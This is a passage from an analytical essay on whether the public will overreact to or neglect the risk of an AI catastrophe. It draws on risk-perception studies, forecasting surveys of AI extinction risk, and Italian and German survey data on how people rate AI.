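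The first result has not replicated well. *Numbing or sensitization?* (2021), by Ziano and colleagues, reports attempts to repeat the first two studies. FORRT's catalogue entry for the original article lists three failed replications of the first study, all with results in the opposite direction, and classifies the overall outcome as mixed.

Separate evidence comes from studies in which the amount people would pay to prevent harm rose much less than the harm did. Yudkowsky cites one in which average offers to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds were $80, $78 and $88. In another, the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water rose about 600-fold, from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people, but the payment to avoid it rose only from $3.78 to $15.23. Payment therefore grew roughly as the risk raised to the power of 0.22. Few households could have paid the $2,300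 or so that a 600-fold increase would have required, but many could surely have offered more than $15.

One explanation for this numbing is that people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they remember. In an article for the British Academy, the psychologist Christopher Olivola notes that most fatal events kill very few people, so people learn to distinguish small tolls much better than large ones. On this account, numbing also comes from the lack of examples. Nobody remembers a disaster that killed a billion people, so a billion deaths and 8 billion both seem simply larger than anything in memory.

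The refugee studies kept the number of lives saved constant and changed the number of people in danger, so they measured how much people care about the proportion saved, which is a slightly different subject from extinction. Jenni and Loewenstein concluded that this proportion is the main reason people do more for identified victims than for statistical ones. In an experiment that Yudkowsky describes, support for airport safety equipment averaged 10.4 out of 20 when it would save "150 lives" and 13.6 when it would save "98% of 150 lives".

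Preventing human extinction should therefore seem especially worthwhile, because it would save 100% of those at risk. But few policies could guarantee that. A safety rule might cut the probability of extinction from 5% to 4.9%, which sounds like a small improvement. With 8 billion people alive, it would still save 8 million lives on average.

### One large loss or many small ones

The psychometric map suggests that people are particularly concerned about hazards that kill many at once. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, asked whether people also show catastrophe aversion, a preference for preventing one large loss rather than many small losses with the same expected total.

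An example from Sunstein illustrates the argument. One environmental problem has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, another has a 50% chance of killing 400, and another is certain to kill 200. All three have an expected toll of 200 deaths. Sunstein would give priority to the danger that could kill 200 million, but fears that in practice it might come last.

The evidence mostly supports his fear. Of the 19 results on life-and-death choices that Rheinberger and Treich list, 13 went against catastrophe aversion, three supported it and three were mixed. In a survey of 222 people about the London Underground, only 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. In a study of road accidents, Rheinberger estimated an exponent of 0.84 for the number of deaths, so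 one accident that killed 100 people counted for about as much as 48 single deaths. Analysts who proposed an exponent above 1, as in the formula for social impact described earlier, expected such an accident to count for more than 100 single deaths.

People may accept large losses for reasons unrelated to numbing. In one study, 53 participants divided a scarce serum among 100 islanders. They could give everyone the same dose, leaving each person with a 10% chance of dying, or give half of them a double dose and the rest nothing, leaving them with chances of 5% and 15% respectively. Both plans had an expected toll of ten deaths. All but one participant chose equal doses, apparently to be fair, although this made a very large number of deaths somewhat more likely.

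The exceptions matter more for AI. A study of energy risks found strong catastrophe aversion for nuclear accidents, and participants paid more attention to how many people an accident would kill than to its probability. Rheinberger and Treich link this aversion to dread and lack of control. If people see advanced AI as they see nuclear power, they may give extra weight to a possible catastrophe instead of neglecting it.

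None of these studies settles the question. Most involved fewer than 1,000 possible deaths, and the researchers told participants the exact probabilities. Answers also depended heavily on wording. In a problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people, 72% chose to save 200 for certain rather than gamble on saving everyone. When researchers described the same options in terms of deaths instead of lives saved, 78% chose the gamble.

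### Danger to oneself

Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone can take the risk seriously without imagining 8 billion deaths, because one of them would be her own. According to Wiener's review, the American government at the time valued each life at $7 million when assessing health regulations. At that rate, eliminating a 1 in 1,000 chance of her own death would be worth $7,000 to her. It would be worth about $2.4 trillion to 340 million Americans, each thinking only of themselves.

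Reasoning about personal danger thus avoids mass numbing, but it does not give people a past example to recall or make a small probability easier to grasp. Some people are also unrealistically optimistic about their own safety, which *Worst-Case Scenarios* in The New Republic gives as one reason they ignore hurricane warnings. A driver can believe that she is more careful than others, but nobody can expect to survive human extinction. People can still assume that humanity will be lucky enough to avoid it.

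Yudkowsky doubted that people connect human extinction with the deaths of people they know. He observed that those who would be horrified to hear that their child had cancer could discuss the extinction of humanity "with perfect calm", and he thought the phrase reminded them of myths and novels. He admitted that his evidence was anecdotal and that, as of 2008, there was no experimental research specifically on the psychology of existential risks.

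### Penalties that nobody could impose

Wiener's point about deterrence is more about the people who might cause a catastrophe than about the public. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected liability is at most $1 billion. The threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to spend more than that on prevention. If the accident would also destroy the courts, lawsuits wouldn't deter the company at all.

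The self-interest of the company's owners covers only a tiny part of the harm. They do not want to die either, and Yudkowsky observes that even "faceless corporations" need a world in which to make a profit. But at $7 million per life, an executive should value a 1 in 1,000 chance of her own death at $7,000, much less than she might earn from a successful product. At the same rate, the risk to the other 8 billion people comes to $56 trillion.

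Self-interest also fails to restrain an executive who does not believe in the danger. Yudkowsky expects that if anyone destroys the world, it will probably be by mistake, and a penalty does little to deter people who are sure they are doing nothing dangerous.

Governments can partly avoid the problem by punishing unsafe conduct before it causes harm. A regulator could fine a company for skipping a required safety test, and that fine would not depend on anyone surviving a disaster. Liability can also work for smaller catastrophes, because courts could still order payment after an oil spill or most AI accidents. *Addressing catastrophic risks*, which discusses oil spills and hurricanes, recommends stronger financial incentives for the parties responsible for a risk.

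### Why governments may neglect a danger that voters fear

Even if most voters worried about AI, their government might do little. In *Panic & predictability* (2006), Posner explained why governments had not prepared for the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. A tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century kills 2,500 a year on average, enough to justify a warning system. But there is only about a 4% chance that it will happen during a politician's four-year term. Officials also have limited attention and ignore risks below some threshold.

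Countries may also wait for one another to pay. Suppose a precaution against an AI catastrophe costs $10 billion and is worth $100 billion to the world. A country with 4% of the world's people gets only $4 billion of that benefit, so it would lose money by paying for the precaution alone. It might therefore refuse even if all its citizens understood the danger.

Rheinberger and Treich describe an experiment in which this happened among people with their own money at stake. Groups of six players received €40 each and had ten rounds to contribute to a common fund. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had left. If it did not, they faced a 90% chance of losing everything. If everyone contributed €2 per round, each player would keep €20, compared with an average of €4 if no one contributed. Only half of the ten groups reached the target. The players could not talk to each other, and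 in later versions that allowed communication, groups were much more likely to succeed.

Worried people can also mislead each other by hiding their worry. Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which smoke entered a room from under a door. When participants were alone, 75% reported it. When three participants were together, someone reported it only 38% of the time, and a participant sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it only 10% of the time. People look to others to find out whether there is an emergency while trying to appear calm themselves. Voters who fear AI but rarely mention it may likewise give politicians the false impression that they aren't worried.

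Preventing a disaster also brings politicians little credit, because nobody sees the deaths it averted. In Rheinberger's study of road accidents, participants said the authorities should be held responsible for repeated small accidents but tended to excuse a rare large one as chance. If voters judge an AI catastrophe the same way, politicians have more to lose from everyday AI failures than from a disaster.

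Officials sometimes act without public pressure. Few people worry about asteroids, yet by May 2006 astronomers had catalogued 159 of the estimated 200 to 250 that were at least a kilometre wide and came close to the Earth's orbit. Posner thought the world still spent too little on the problem, at about $4 million a year. He valued the loss from a two-kilometre asteroid that killed 1.5 billion people at $3 quadrillion. He considered the spending appropriate for an annual probability of about 1 in 750 million ($4 million divided by $3 quadrillion), but the estimated probability was about 1 in 250,000, some 3,000 times higher.

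Parson found the conclusion persuasive but criticised the method, which ignores how much each dollar would reduce the risk. If nothing could stop an asteroid, the right amount to spend on stopping it would be zero. A more basic problem with AI is that there is no agreed probability to put into the calculation. Fischhoff saw this as the weakest point in Posner's argument, because one cannot know that society is doing too little about a risk without knowing how large the risk is. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 10 could reasonably call the public's reaction neglect, while someone who puts it at 1 in 10 million could reasonably call the same reaction panic.

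## Why the two arguments disagree and what would tell them apart

Those who expect the public to overreact to AI risk measure how dangerous people say it is, while those who expect neglect measure how often people think about it. Both sides could therefore cite a person who rates losing control of AI as extremely dangerous and then doesn't think about it again for a year. They also disagree about what frightens people and how large the danger is.

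### Ratings and actions

Psychometric researchers record how people answer questions about a hazard, while neglect theory is about the attention, money and effort people give a danger without being asked about it. A questionnaire can't show how often people think about a hazard, because it makes every participant think about it. Participants can also want all 30 hazards on the 1978 list to be safer without giving anything up, whereas a government with a fixed budget has to choose among them.

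Worry may be limited in a similar way. In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, Elke Weber (2006) describes an experiment in which Argentine farmers made decisions about two imaginary growing seasons. When they received a forecast of bad weather for the second season, they worried more about the climate and less about politics, although the political risk was the same. Within each season, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate (correlations of about −0.5). If worry about AI works like this, a war or a recession could move AI down people's list of concerns even if they still rated it as dangerous.

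Worried people may also take one step against a danger, feel better and stop too soon. Weber calls this tendency "single action bias". Radiologists who find one abnormality on an X-ray often stop searching and miss the rest. In the early 1990s, farmers concerned about global warming changed their production methods, protected their prices or lobbied the government, but hardly ever did more than one of these. Some of the evidence may have another explanation. For example, farmers who could store grain were less likely to have crop insurance, but perhaps because they needed it less. If the bias is real, people who sign a petition about AI and politicians who pass one AI law may feel that they have done their part.

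The history of nuclear weapons suggests another reason strong fear might change little. In the 1950s American schools showed children a film in which a cartoon turtle taught them to take cover if an atomic bomb exploded. The historian Guy Oakes argued that officials used civil defence mainly to show that they had the situation under control, not to teach people how to survive. When an advocate of civil defence later asked people in Baltimore about the shelter signs in their neighbourhoods, hardly anyone remembered seeing them.

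One interpretation is that fear leads to action only when it has a specific target. A voter can demand that a company carry out a safety audit it skipped, but it is much less clear what she should demand about "AI risk" in general. This would partly reconcile the two arguments, because the public could dread AI as Slovic's map predicts and still do very little about it. The idea is plausible but hard to test. Governments signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, 18 years after Hiroshima. The delay could have been a long failure to respond, or the time public fear needed to take effect.

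Precautions do not always require public fear, either. Airlines made flying much safer partly by letting crews report their mistakes without punishment, and this did not take a public campaign. Engineers and officials could take precautions against AI in the same way, so the amount of precaution is an imperfect measure of how worried the public is.

### Terrorism and climate change

If a vivid image is enough to alarm people, films and warnings could make them fear AI before it has done much harm. If people need to remember a real event, they will stay fairly calm until a disaster.

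American reactions to terrorism and climate change look like a test of these two ideas. Sunstein compared them in *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change* (2007). Both dangers could be catastrophic, but the United States responded aggressively to terrorism and did very little about climate change. The Iraq war had already cost the country more than the expected cost of complying with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases. The war had purposes besides preventing terrorism, so this comparison exaggerates the difference, but the difference was still large.

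Sunstein argues that people weigh costs and benefits intuitively. Americans expected measures against terrorism to protect them soon at an acceptable price, but they expected little near-term benefit from measures against climate change and were unwilling to pay much for them. The attacks of 11 September 2001 influenced this judgement because they were easy to recall, encouraged probability neglect and gave people somebody to be angry with. Climate change had no comparable event or enemy, and people tend to give distant harm little weight. Sunstein concluded that Americans would support strong climate measures only if the measures were cheap or if new information, perhaps from a dramatic incident, convinced them that they had much to gain soon.

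Weber puts more emphasis on feeling. She argues that people take precautions because they worry, and that global warming caused little worry because few people had personally noticed serious harm from it. Scientists' statistics were a weak substitute for that experience. People also tend to imagine distant events in abstract terms, so coastal flooding in 30 years arouses much less emotion than a hurricane due tomorrow.

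She also considered where global warming belonged on Slovic's map. People who imagined slow changes in temperature and rainfall would see a familiar risk that they could escape, if necessary, by moving from Miami to Vancouver. They were likely to dread only rapid, catastrophic change, as in the 2004 film *The Day After Tomorrow*.

The comparison between terrorism and global warming is less useful as a test because both arguments can explain how Americans reacted to each. Americans dreaded terrorism and remembered an attack, while most did not dread global warming and remembered no disaster that they blamed on it. A better test would be a hazard that people dread but have never experienced, and losing control of AI may be one.

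AI resembles terrorism in that a loss of control could be sudden, ordinary people could do little to protect themselves, and they would have companies to blame. It resembles climate change in that the warnings come mostly from specialists, the precautions would cost money now for an uncertain benefit later, and the danger comes from something people find useful every day. It differs from both because AI researchers disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas in 2007 nobody doubted that terrorists existed and climate scientists largely agreed that warming was serious.

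The words people hear may also affect which case AI resembles more. Weber cites research in which reports of "mad cow disease" caused more fear than reports that used a scientific name for the disorder. "Rogue AI" may likewise alarm people more than "misalignment".

### When people exaggerate a small probability and when they ignore it

How people react to a small probability depends partly on how they learn about it. Weber gives the example of a childhood vaccine that causes seizures in about 1 in 14,000 children. Some parents who read this figure decide against the vaccine. Doctors know the same figure, but they also remember thousands of children who had no serious side effects. Doctors have other reasons to recommend vaccines too, such as protecting the public. People who build AI may be like the doctors, because they have used it for years without a catastrophe. But experience can also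 make experts more worried, as it did for climate scientists who saw the effects of warming in the Arctic.

In an experiment by Weber and two colleagues, participants chose between two decks of cards. Every card in one deck paid $9. In the other, 90% of the cards paid $10 and the rest paid nothing. Only 24% of participants chose the certain $9 when they learned about the decks by drawing sample cards, compared with 72% when they saw the amounts and probabilities in a chart. The small chance of winning nothing mattered much more to people who read about it than to those who learned about it by experience.

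Prospect theory, the work of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, deals with choices in which people know the probabilities. It replaces each probability p with a decision weight w(p), which measures how much an outcome counts in the choice. In their 1992 version, the formula is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

For losses, they estimated γ at 0.69. A 1% chance then counts as about 4%, and a 0.1% chance as about 0.8%. Large probabilities count for less than they should, so a 99% chance counts as about 95%. If the formula applies to AI, someone who reads that it has a 1% chance of killing everyone may act as if the chance were four times as high.

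Yet people sometimes treat a small probability as zero. Some residents of flood plains, for example, don't buy flood insurance even when it is subsidised. Weber suggests, as a hypothesis to test, that a hazard's position on the psychometric map may determine which mistake people make. They would exaggerate a small chance of something they dread and ignore a small chance of something that doesn't worry them. If this is right, people should exaggerate the chance of losing control of AI but ignore a small chance that a chatbot's advice will harm them.

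The wording of a probability also affects how people judge a risk. A 1 in 4 million chance of dying on a car trip seems negligible, but someone who makes 40,000 trips in her life has about a 1% chance of dying on one of them. In surveys linked to a 2022 forecasting tournament, the public's median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5% with one wording. With another, which asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different example probabilities, it was 1 in 15 million. If people's answers depend this much on the wording, they probably have no settled estimate to exaggerate or ignore.

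A single event can also move a society from one mistake to the other. Weber describes learning from experience as an impression that people keep updating, with recent events counting the most. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year and does 100 units of harm, so the appropriate level of concern is 1. Each year, people move their concern one fifth of the way towards the harm they have just seen:

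new concern = old concern + 0.2 × (this year's harm − old concern)

After a long quiet period, concern is close to 0. It jumps to 20 in the year of a disaster, then falls by a fifth each year and is below 1 again after 14 years. Over many centuries, average concern would be about right, but people would be too calm in about 87% of years and too alarmed in the others, often by a wide margin. In this simple model, concern about an AI catastrophe stays at zero until one happens, however dangerous AI becomes. The model leaves out warnings and films, which the overreaction argument relies on.

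A smaller disaster may come first. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports predictions, made in May and June 2026, of how likely an AI-driven event is to kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median probability was 62% among AI experts and 70% among superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, but 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it occurs, has an even chance of happening by 2035. They most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, neither of which would necessarily make people think of losing control of AI.

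### Choosing the yardstick

Suppose the public acts as if the chance of an AI catastrophe this century were 1%. Its response is ten times too strong if the true chance is 0.1%, but only a fifth as strong as it should be if the true chance is 5%.

The sums involved can be very large. Suppose a catastrophe would do $100 trillion in damage, about a year's output of the world economy, and a safety programme would halve the chance of it. A public that believes the chance is 1% should be willing to pay up to ½ × 0.01 × $100 trillion, or $500 billion. But the programme is worth $50 billion if the true chance is 0.1%, and $2.5 trillion if it is 5%.

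One can sometimes criticise a reaction without knowing the exact probability of catastrophe. If governments refused to pay even $20 billion for this programme, they would be doing too little unless the chance was below 0.04% ($20 billion divided by $50 trillion). But that threshold would rise to 2% if the programme reduced the chance by a hundredth instead of a half, and experts' estimates fall on both sides of 2%.

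In 2023 Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and several colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 1,321 of them answered a question about the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. A public that acted as if the chance were 10% would be overreacting if judged by the median, but underreacting if judged by the mean.

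The two figures can differ this much because a few high answers raise the mean but not the median. If five researchers answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65%, the median is 5% and the mean is about 16%. The mean makes sense if each researcher is equally likely to be right, but the median is safer if some of the extreme answers are careless. High answers were common, though. Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of the researchers, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

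The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a different outcome, an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. The table shows the experts' median estimates under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
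|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures are not directly comparable with those from the 2023 survey because they describe different outcomes. The death of a tenth of humanity is far from extinction, and a permanent loss of human power need not kill anybody. Forecasters also disagree about the same outcome. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a median probability of about 2% that AI would cause a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, and experts gave 12%.

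Language models agree with one another much more closely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the 2023 survey question. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. This agreement does not settle the matter, because developers train their models on much of the same text, and the models may have learned from the same human estimates.

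Forecasters' past performance might help readers decide whose estimates to trust. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054, but AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

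Todd scored forecasts about capabilities and revenue, not about danger. Someone who expected rapid progress may still be wrong about whether it will kill people. But the two subjects are connected, because the experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if progress was rapid and 2% in the slower scenario. Suppose a forecaster accepts these figures and considers only these two scenarios. If she gives rapid progress a 20% chance, her overall estimate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. If recent progress persuades her to raise that chance to 60%, her estimate becomes 6.8%, and a public reaction she had considered roughly proportionate now looks too weak to her.

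Forecasters did not always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60% and the best AI scored 72.6%. The only large miss was on a cybersecurity test, where forecasters were 20 percentage points too low. It would therefore be wrong to assume that every forecast about AI needs the same upward correction.

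The record on capabilities also affects how to interpret the public's 35% forecast for a major harm event. People who gave low estimates may have done so because they expected AI to remain fairly weak, and they might still be very worried about a more powerful system.

### Predictions that could separate the arguments

High ratings on a questionnaire fit both arguments. Better evidence would come from asking people what worries them without mentioning AI, asking what they would give up to make AI safer, and observing how they respond to warnings before any disaster. An experimenter could also repeat Zeckhauser and Sunstein's arsenic study with an AI takeover in place of cancer and probabilities of 0.1% and 1%. If a vivid description of the takeover raised the amount people would pay at low probabilities and made them ignore the difference between 0.1% and 1%, that would support the overreaction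 argument. If the vivid description had little effect on what they would pay, the neglect argument would look stronger.

Government action is harder to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert and superforecaster gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Officials might impose such a restriction because voters are frightened, or they might act on expert advice while most voters pay no attention.

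The predictions below apply before a major AI disaster. Afterwards, both arguments predict alarm.

| What to measure | If the public overreacts | If the public neglects the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | High dread, high unknown risk and high perceived risk | Possibly just as high when a survey asks |
| Rank among worries | Near the top, even when nobody mentions AI | Below everyday problems such as prices and health |
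| Expert–public gap | The public is more worried than experts | Experts are more worried than the public |
| Response to warnings | Vivid warnings cause lasting alarm, even if the probability is tiny | Warnings cause little concern, or concern that soon fades |
| Support for regulation | Strong support for strict rules, even at a high price | Broad support in surveys that falls when people learn the cost |
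| Costly action | More than the best estimate of the danger justifies | Less than the best estimate justifies |

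## How people rate AI on the scales

The prediction that AI scores high on dread and unknown risk should be the easiest of these to check, but few researchers have checked it. Many researchers who study AI cite Slovic and the psychometric paradigm, but most of them only ask people how risky and how useful they think AI is. Their results can show whether people like AI, but not how it scores on dread and unknown risk.

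### Seven digital threats

Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) measured both dimensions in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*. In April 2025 they asked 300 Italian workers, 156 of them in IT, to rate seven digital threats, including generative AI. Participants first rated the overall risk of each threat from 1 to 7, then answered nine more questions on seven-point scales.

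Five of these questions made up the dread score: whether people can control the harm, how many people face the risk, whether it is common or terrifying, whether it is fatal, and whether people take it on voluntarily. The other four made up the unknown score: whether the effects are delayed, whether the risk is new, how well workers know it, and how well experts know it. Each score is a simple average of the answers to its questions.

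| Threat | Overall risk | Dread | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of passwords and other credentials | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

AI was by far the least known of the seven threats, but its dread score was only the fourth highest and almost exactly average for the group (4.35). Carbone and colleagues place AI in the quadrant of high dread and high unknown risk. This is fair relative to the middle of the scale, since both scores are a little above 4.

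Participants also considered AI less risky than everything except internet browsing. The choice of threats probably explains much of this. Malware, phishing and theft are harmful by definition, whereas Carbone and colleagues described generative AI to participants as technology, such as ChatGPT, that produces texts, images and videos, and mentioned no harm. Browsing is the fairest comparison because people use both AI and the internet for their benefits. AI scored 0.6 points higher than browsing on overall risk, 0.7 higher on dread and 1.35 higher on the unknown.

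The result resembles the illustrative position of "using a chatbot", among unfamiliar products that people do not much dread, and does not show how people would rate losing control of AI. A loss of control would stand out most on the scale for whether a hazard kills many people at once. Participants in 1978 used that scale, but the Italian workers instead rated how many people are exposed to the hazard. AI could score high on this last scale because many people use chatbots, even if nobody expected it to kill anyone.

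Workers who dreaded AI more also considered it riskier. The correlation was 0.47, the strongest for any of the seven threats. This corresponds to about 22% of the variance in perceived risk, close to the 20% that Sjöberg reported for individuals. The unknown score was almost uncorrelated with the perceived risk of AI (−0.05). These workers found AI unfamiliar, but that does not seem to be why some of them considered it dangerous. However, the unknown score averages four qualities, whose effects could cancel out. Someone might see more risk in AI because experts do not understand it, and less because any harm seems far off.

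All seven threats involve computers, so the study cannot show whether people dread AI more than pesticides or nuclear reactors. Very few studies compare AI with non-digital hazards on the full set of scales. Hussain and colleagues included AI in the Basel Risk Norms, but they collected those ratings before ChatGPT launched.

Researchers often assume where AI falls on the scales. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), which links people's concerns about AI to their concerns about road safety, calls AI "prototypically high in novelty and low in perceived controllability". The Italian data support the claim about novelty, but they don't show whether perceived controllability is low, because the published dread scores combine control with four other qualities.

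### How the Italian workers differed

IT workers rated their own knowledge of cybersecurity higher than other workers did (4.85 out of 7, compared with 3.70) and took more precautions, such as checking where a link leads before clicking. Both groups thought they were less at risk from cyber threats than other people of the same age and expertise, and IT workers were more optimistic in this respect. The study does not report separate AI ratings for the two groups.

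It does offer indirect evidence. Carbone and colleagues used cluster analysis, which groups people with similar answers, to sort the workers into four profiles based on their dread and unknown scores for all seven threats.

| Profile | Share of workers | Share of profile in IT | Dread of AI | Unknown score for AI | Precautions (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilant Realists | 12% | 78% | 4.67 | 4.07 | 4.13 |
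| Under-concerned Optimists | 32% | 57% | 4.12 | 4.42 | 4.02 |
| Anxious & Uncertain | 25% | 46% | 4.95 | 4.79 | 3.84 |
| Concerned Bystanders | 30% | 41% | 4.10 | 4.52 | 3.53 |

The profile with the highest share of IT workers had the lowest unknown score for AI but the second-highest dread score. Technical knowledge may therefore make AI seem less mysterious without making it less frightening. It also seems to reduce the mystery less for AI than for older threats. The profiles' unknown scores for credential theft ranged from 2.03 to 3.60, while those for AI, the least known threat in every profile, stayed between 4.07 and 4.79.

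The two profiles with the most dread of malware also had the most dread of AI. This fits the argument from cultural theory in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* that people who worry about one technological hazard tend to worry about related ones. Part of what looks like a reaction to AI may therefore be a general tendency to find technology threatening.

The profiles differ less than their names suggest. Concerned Bystanders, for example, dreaded AI no more than Under-concerned Optimists did. The average silhouette width, a standard measure of how clearly groups separate, was 0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1. A value near 0 means that many people fit a neighbouring group about as well as their own. Carbone and colleagues call this "moderate" cohesion, but the result looks more like a continuous range of opinion that the analysis divided into four.

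### Seventy-one statements about AI

A team at RWTH Aachen University also describes its work as psychometric, but measures risk and benefit instead of dread and the unknown. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 1,100 people chosen to represent the German population. Each participant rated a random 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do or cause within ten years. They judged how likely each development was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether they would consider it positive or negative if it came true. The researchers call this last judgement "value".

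*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* compares the public's answers with those of 119 academic AI experts. The table shows six of the statements. The researchers converted the six-point scales to scores from −100 to 100, where 0 is the middle and each step is worth 40 points, so the likelihood scores are not probabilities.

| Within ten years, AI … | Likelihood: public | Likelihood: experts | Risk: public | Risk: experts | Benefit: public | Benefit: experts |
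|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −20 | −76 | 42 | 31 | −29 | −76 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | −24 | 57 | 44 | −24 | −33 |
| is more intelligent than humans | 18 | −6 | 49 | 16 | 5 | 12 |
| drives cars independently | 69 | 60 | 36 | −11 | 22 | 55 |
| destroys many jobs | 46 | 57 | 49 | 46 | −14 | 13 |
| supervises our private life | 56 | 61 | 67 | 65 | −28 | −4 |

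The public saw some risk in almost every statement about AI. The average risk score was 35, and the few statements that scored below 0 included AI being humorous and AI creating valuable art. Misuse by criminals (68), supervision of private life (67) and AI determining warfare (66) scored highest.

Participants rated the personal risk from AI destroying humanity surprisingly low. Such an event would kill all of them, yet they rated it less risky than supervision of their private lives and only slightly riskier than self-driving cars. Some may have rated it lower because they thought it unlikely. Others may not have connected the phrase with their own death, as Yudkowsky suspected of people who discuss extinction calmly.

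A third possibility is that participants answered quickly. The median participant took under ten minutes to finish the survey, which included 75 ratings of the statements and a set of personality questions. Participants rated the destruction of humanity about 2.8 on average on a scale from 1 (useless) to 6 (useful), although hardly anyone can think it useful. *Perception Gaps* accepts that the answers reflect feelings more than careful thought, so they are a better guide to people's first reactions to AI than to their considered opinions about extinction.

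### What made a development seem good or bad

*Mapping Public Perception* calculated how perceived risk and benefit combine to predict the average value of each statement. Leaving out a small and statistically insignificant term, the formula is

value = 1 − 0.49 × risk + 0.67 × benefit

For AI destroying many jobs, this gives 1 − 0.49 × 49 + 0.67 × (−14), or about −32, compared with an actual value score of −34. Benefit affects value more than risk does, since ten extra points of benefit raise value by 6.7, while ten extra points of risk lower it by 4.9.

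People gave more weight to benefits than to risks, but they saw so few benefits that perceived risk is the main reason AI's average value was negative. The average risk score of 35 contributes about −17 and the average benefit score of −5 contributes about −3, which together account for nearly all of the average value of −20.

The formula explains 96.5% of the variance in value between statements. As with the 1978 hazards, averaging over many people makes the fit look much better than it would for single answers. The questions also overlap, because someone who has just called a development useful and safe is very unlikely to call it negative.

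The perceived likelihood of a development had almost no correlation with its perceived value (0.05) and only a weak, statistically insignificant one with its perceived risk (0.15). The question about value told participants to assume that the development had come true, so they had no reason to consider its probability. The low correlation with value is therefore not evidence of probability neglect.

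### Why perceived benefit falls as perceived risk rises

In the German survey, the statements that people considered riskier also seemed less useful to them, with a correlation of −0.52. Individual participants who saw more risk in the statements they rated also tended to see less benefit (−0.64).

Such an inverse relationship is not inevitable. People accept the danger of surgery because of its benefits. Societies also tend to abandon dangerous technologies that are useless, so one might expect the dangerous ones that remain to be especially useful. AI could easily be another example, since the same knowledge of chemistry that lets a system discover medicines might also let it help somebody make a poison.

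The affect heuristic offers one explanation, since a single good or bad feeling about AI would influence both answers. *Perception Gaps* suggests instead that people adjust their judgements to be consistent because mixed opinions are uncomfortable. Suppose a woman decides that AI is useful because it helped diagnose her father's cancer. She may then play down the chance that the same system will leak his medical records, to avoid feeling torn. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

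Some of the relationship also comes from the wording of the statements. Participants in 1978 rated technologies, such as X-rays, which can do both good and harm. Many of the German statements describe outcomes that are already good or bad, such as AI improving health or dividing society. Almost anyone will give an outcome that is bad by definition a high risk score and a low benefit score. This affects the comparison between statements more than the comparison between people, because everyone drew from the same list, although some will have drawn gloomier statements than others.

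The relationship was much weaker among the experts (−0.30), who were more willing to call a development both risky and useful. For AI that can recreate itself, they gave a risk score of 60 and a benefit score of 19, whereas the public gave 52 and −13. This is consistent with people relying more on a general impression when they know less about the details.

The inverse relationship makes a high risk rating harder to interpret. The rating may reflect a belief that AI is dangerous, or a dislike of AI for other reasons, such as seeing no use for it. In the second case, a helpful new product could lower the rating even if AI had become no safer.

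### Experts and the German public

On average, the experts rated the statements less risky than the public did (19 against 35) and more beneficial (15 against −5). Benefit influenced participants' overall opinions of AI more than risk did, about twice as much among the public and about three times as much among the experts.

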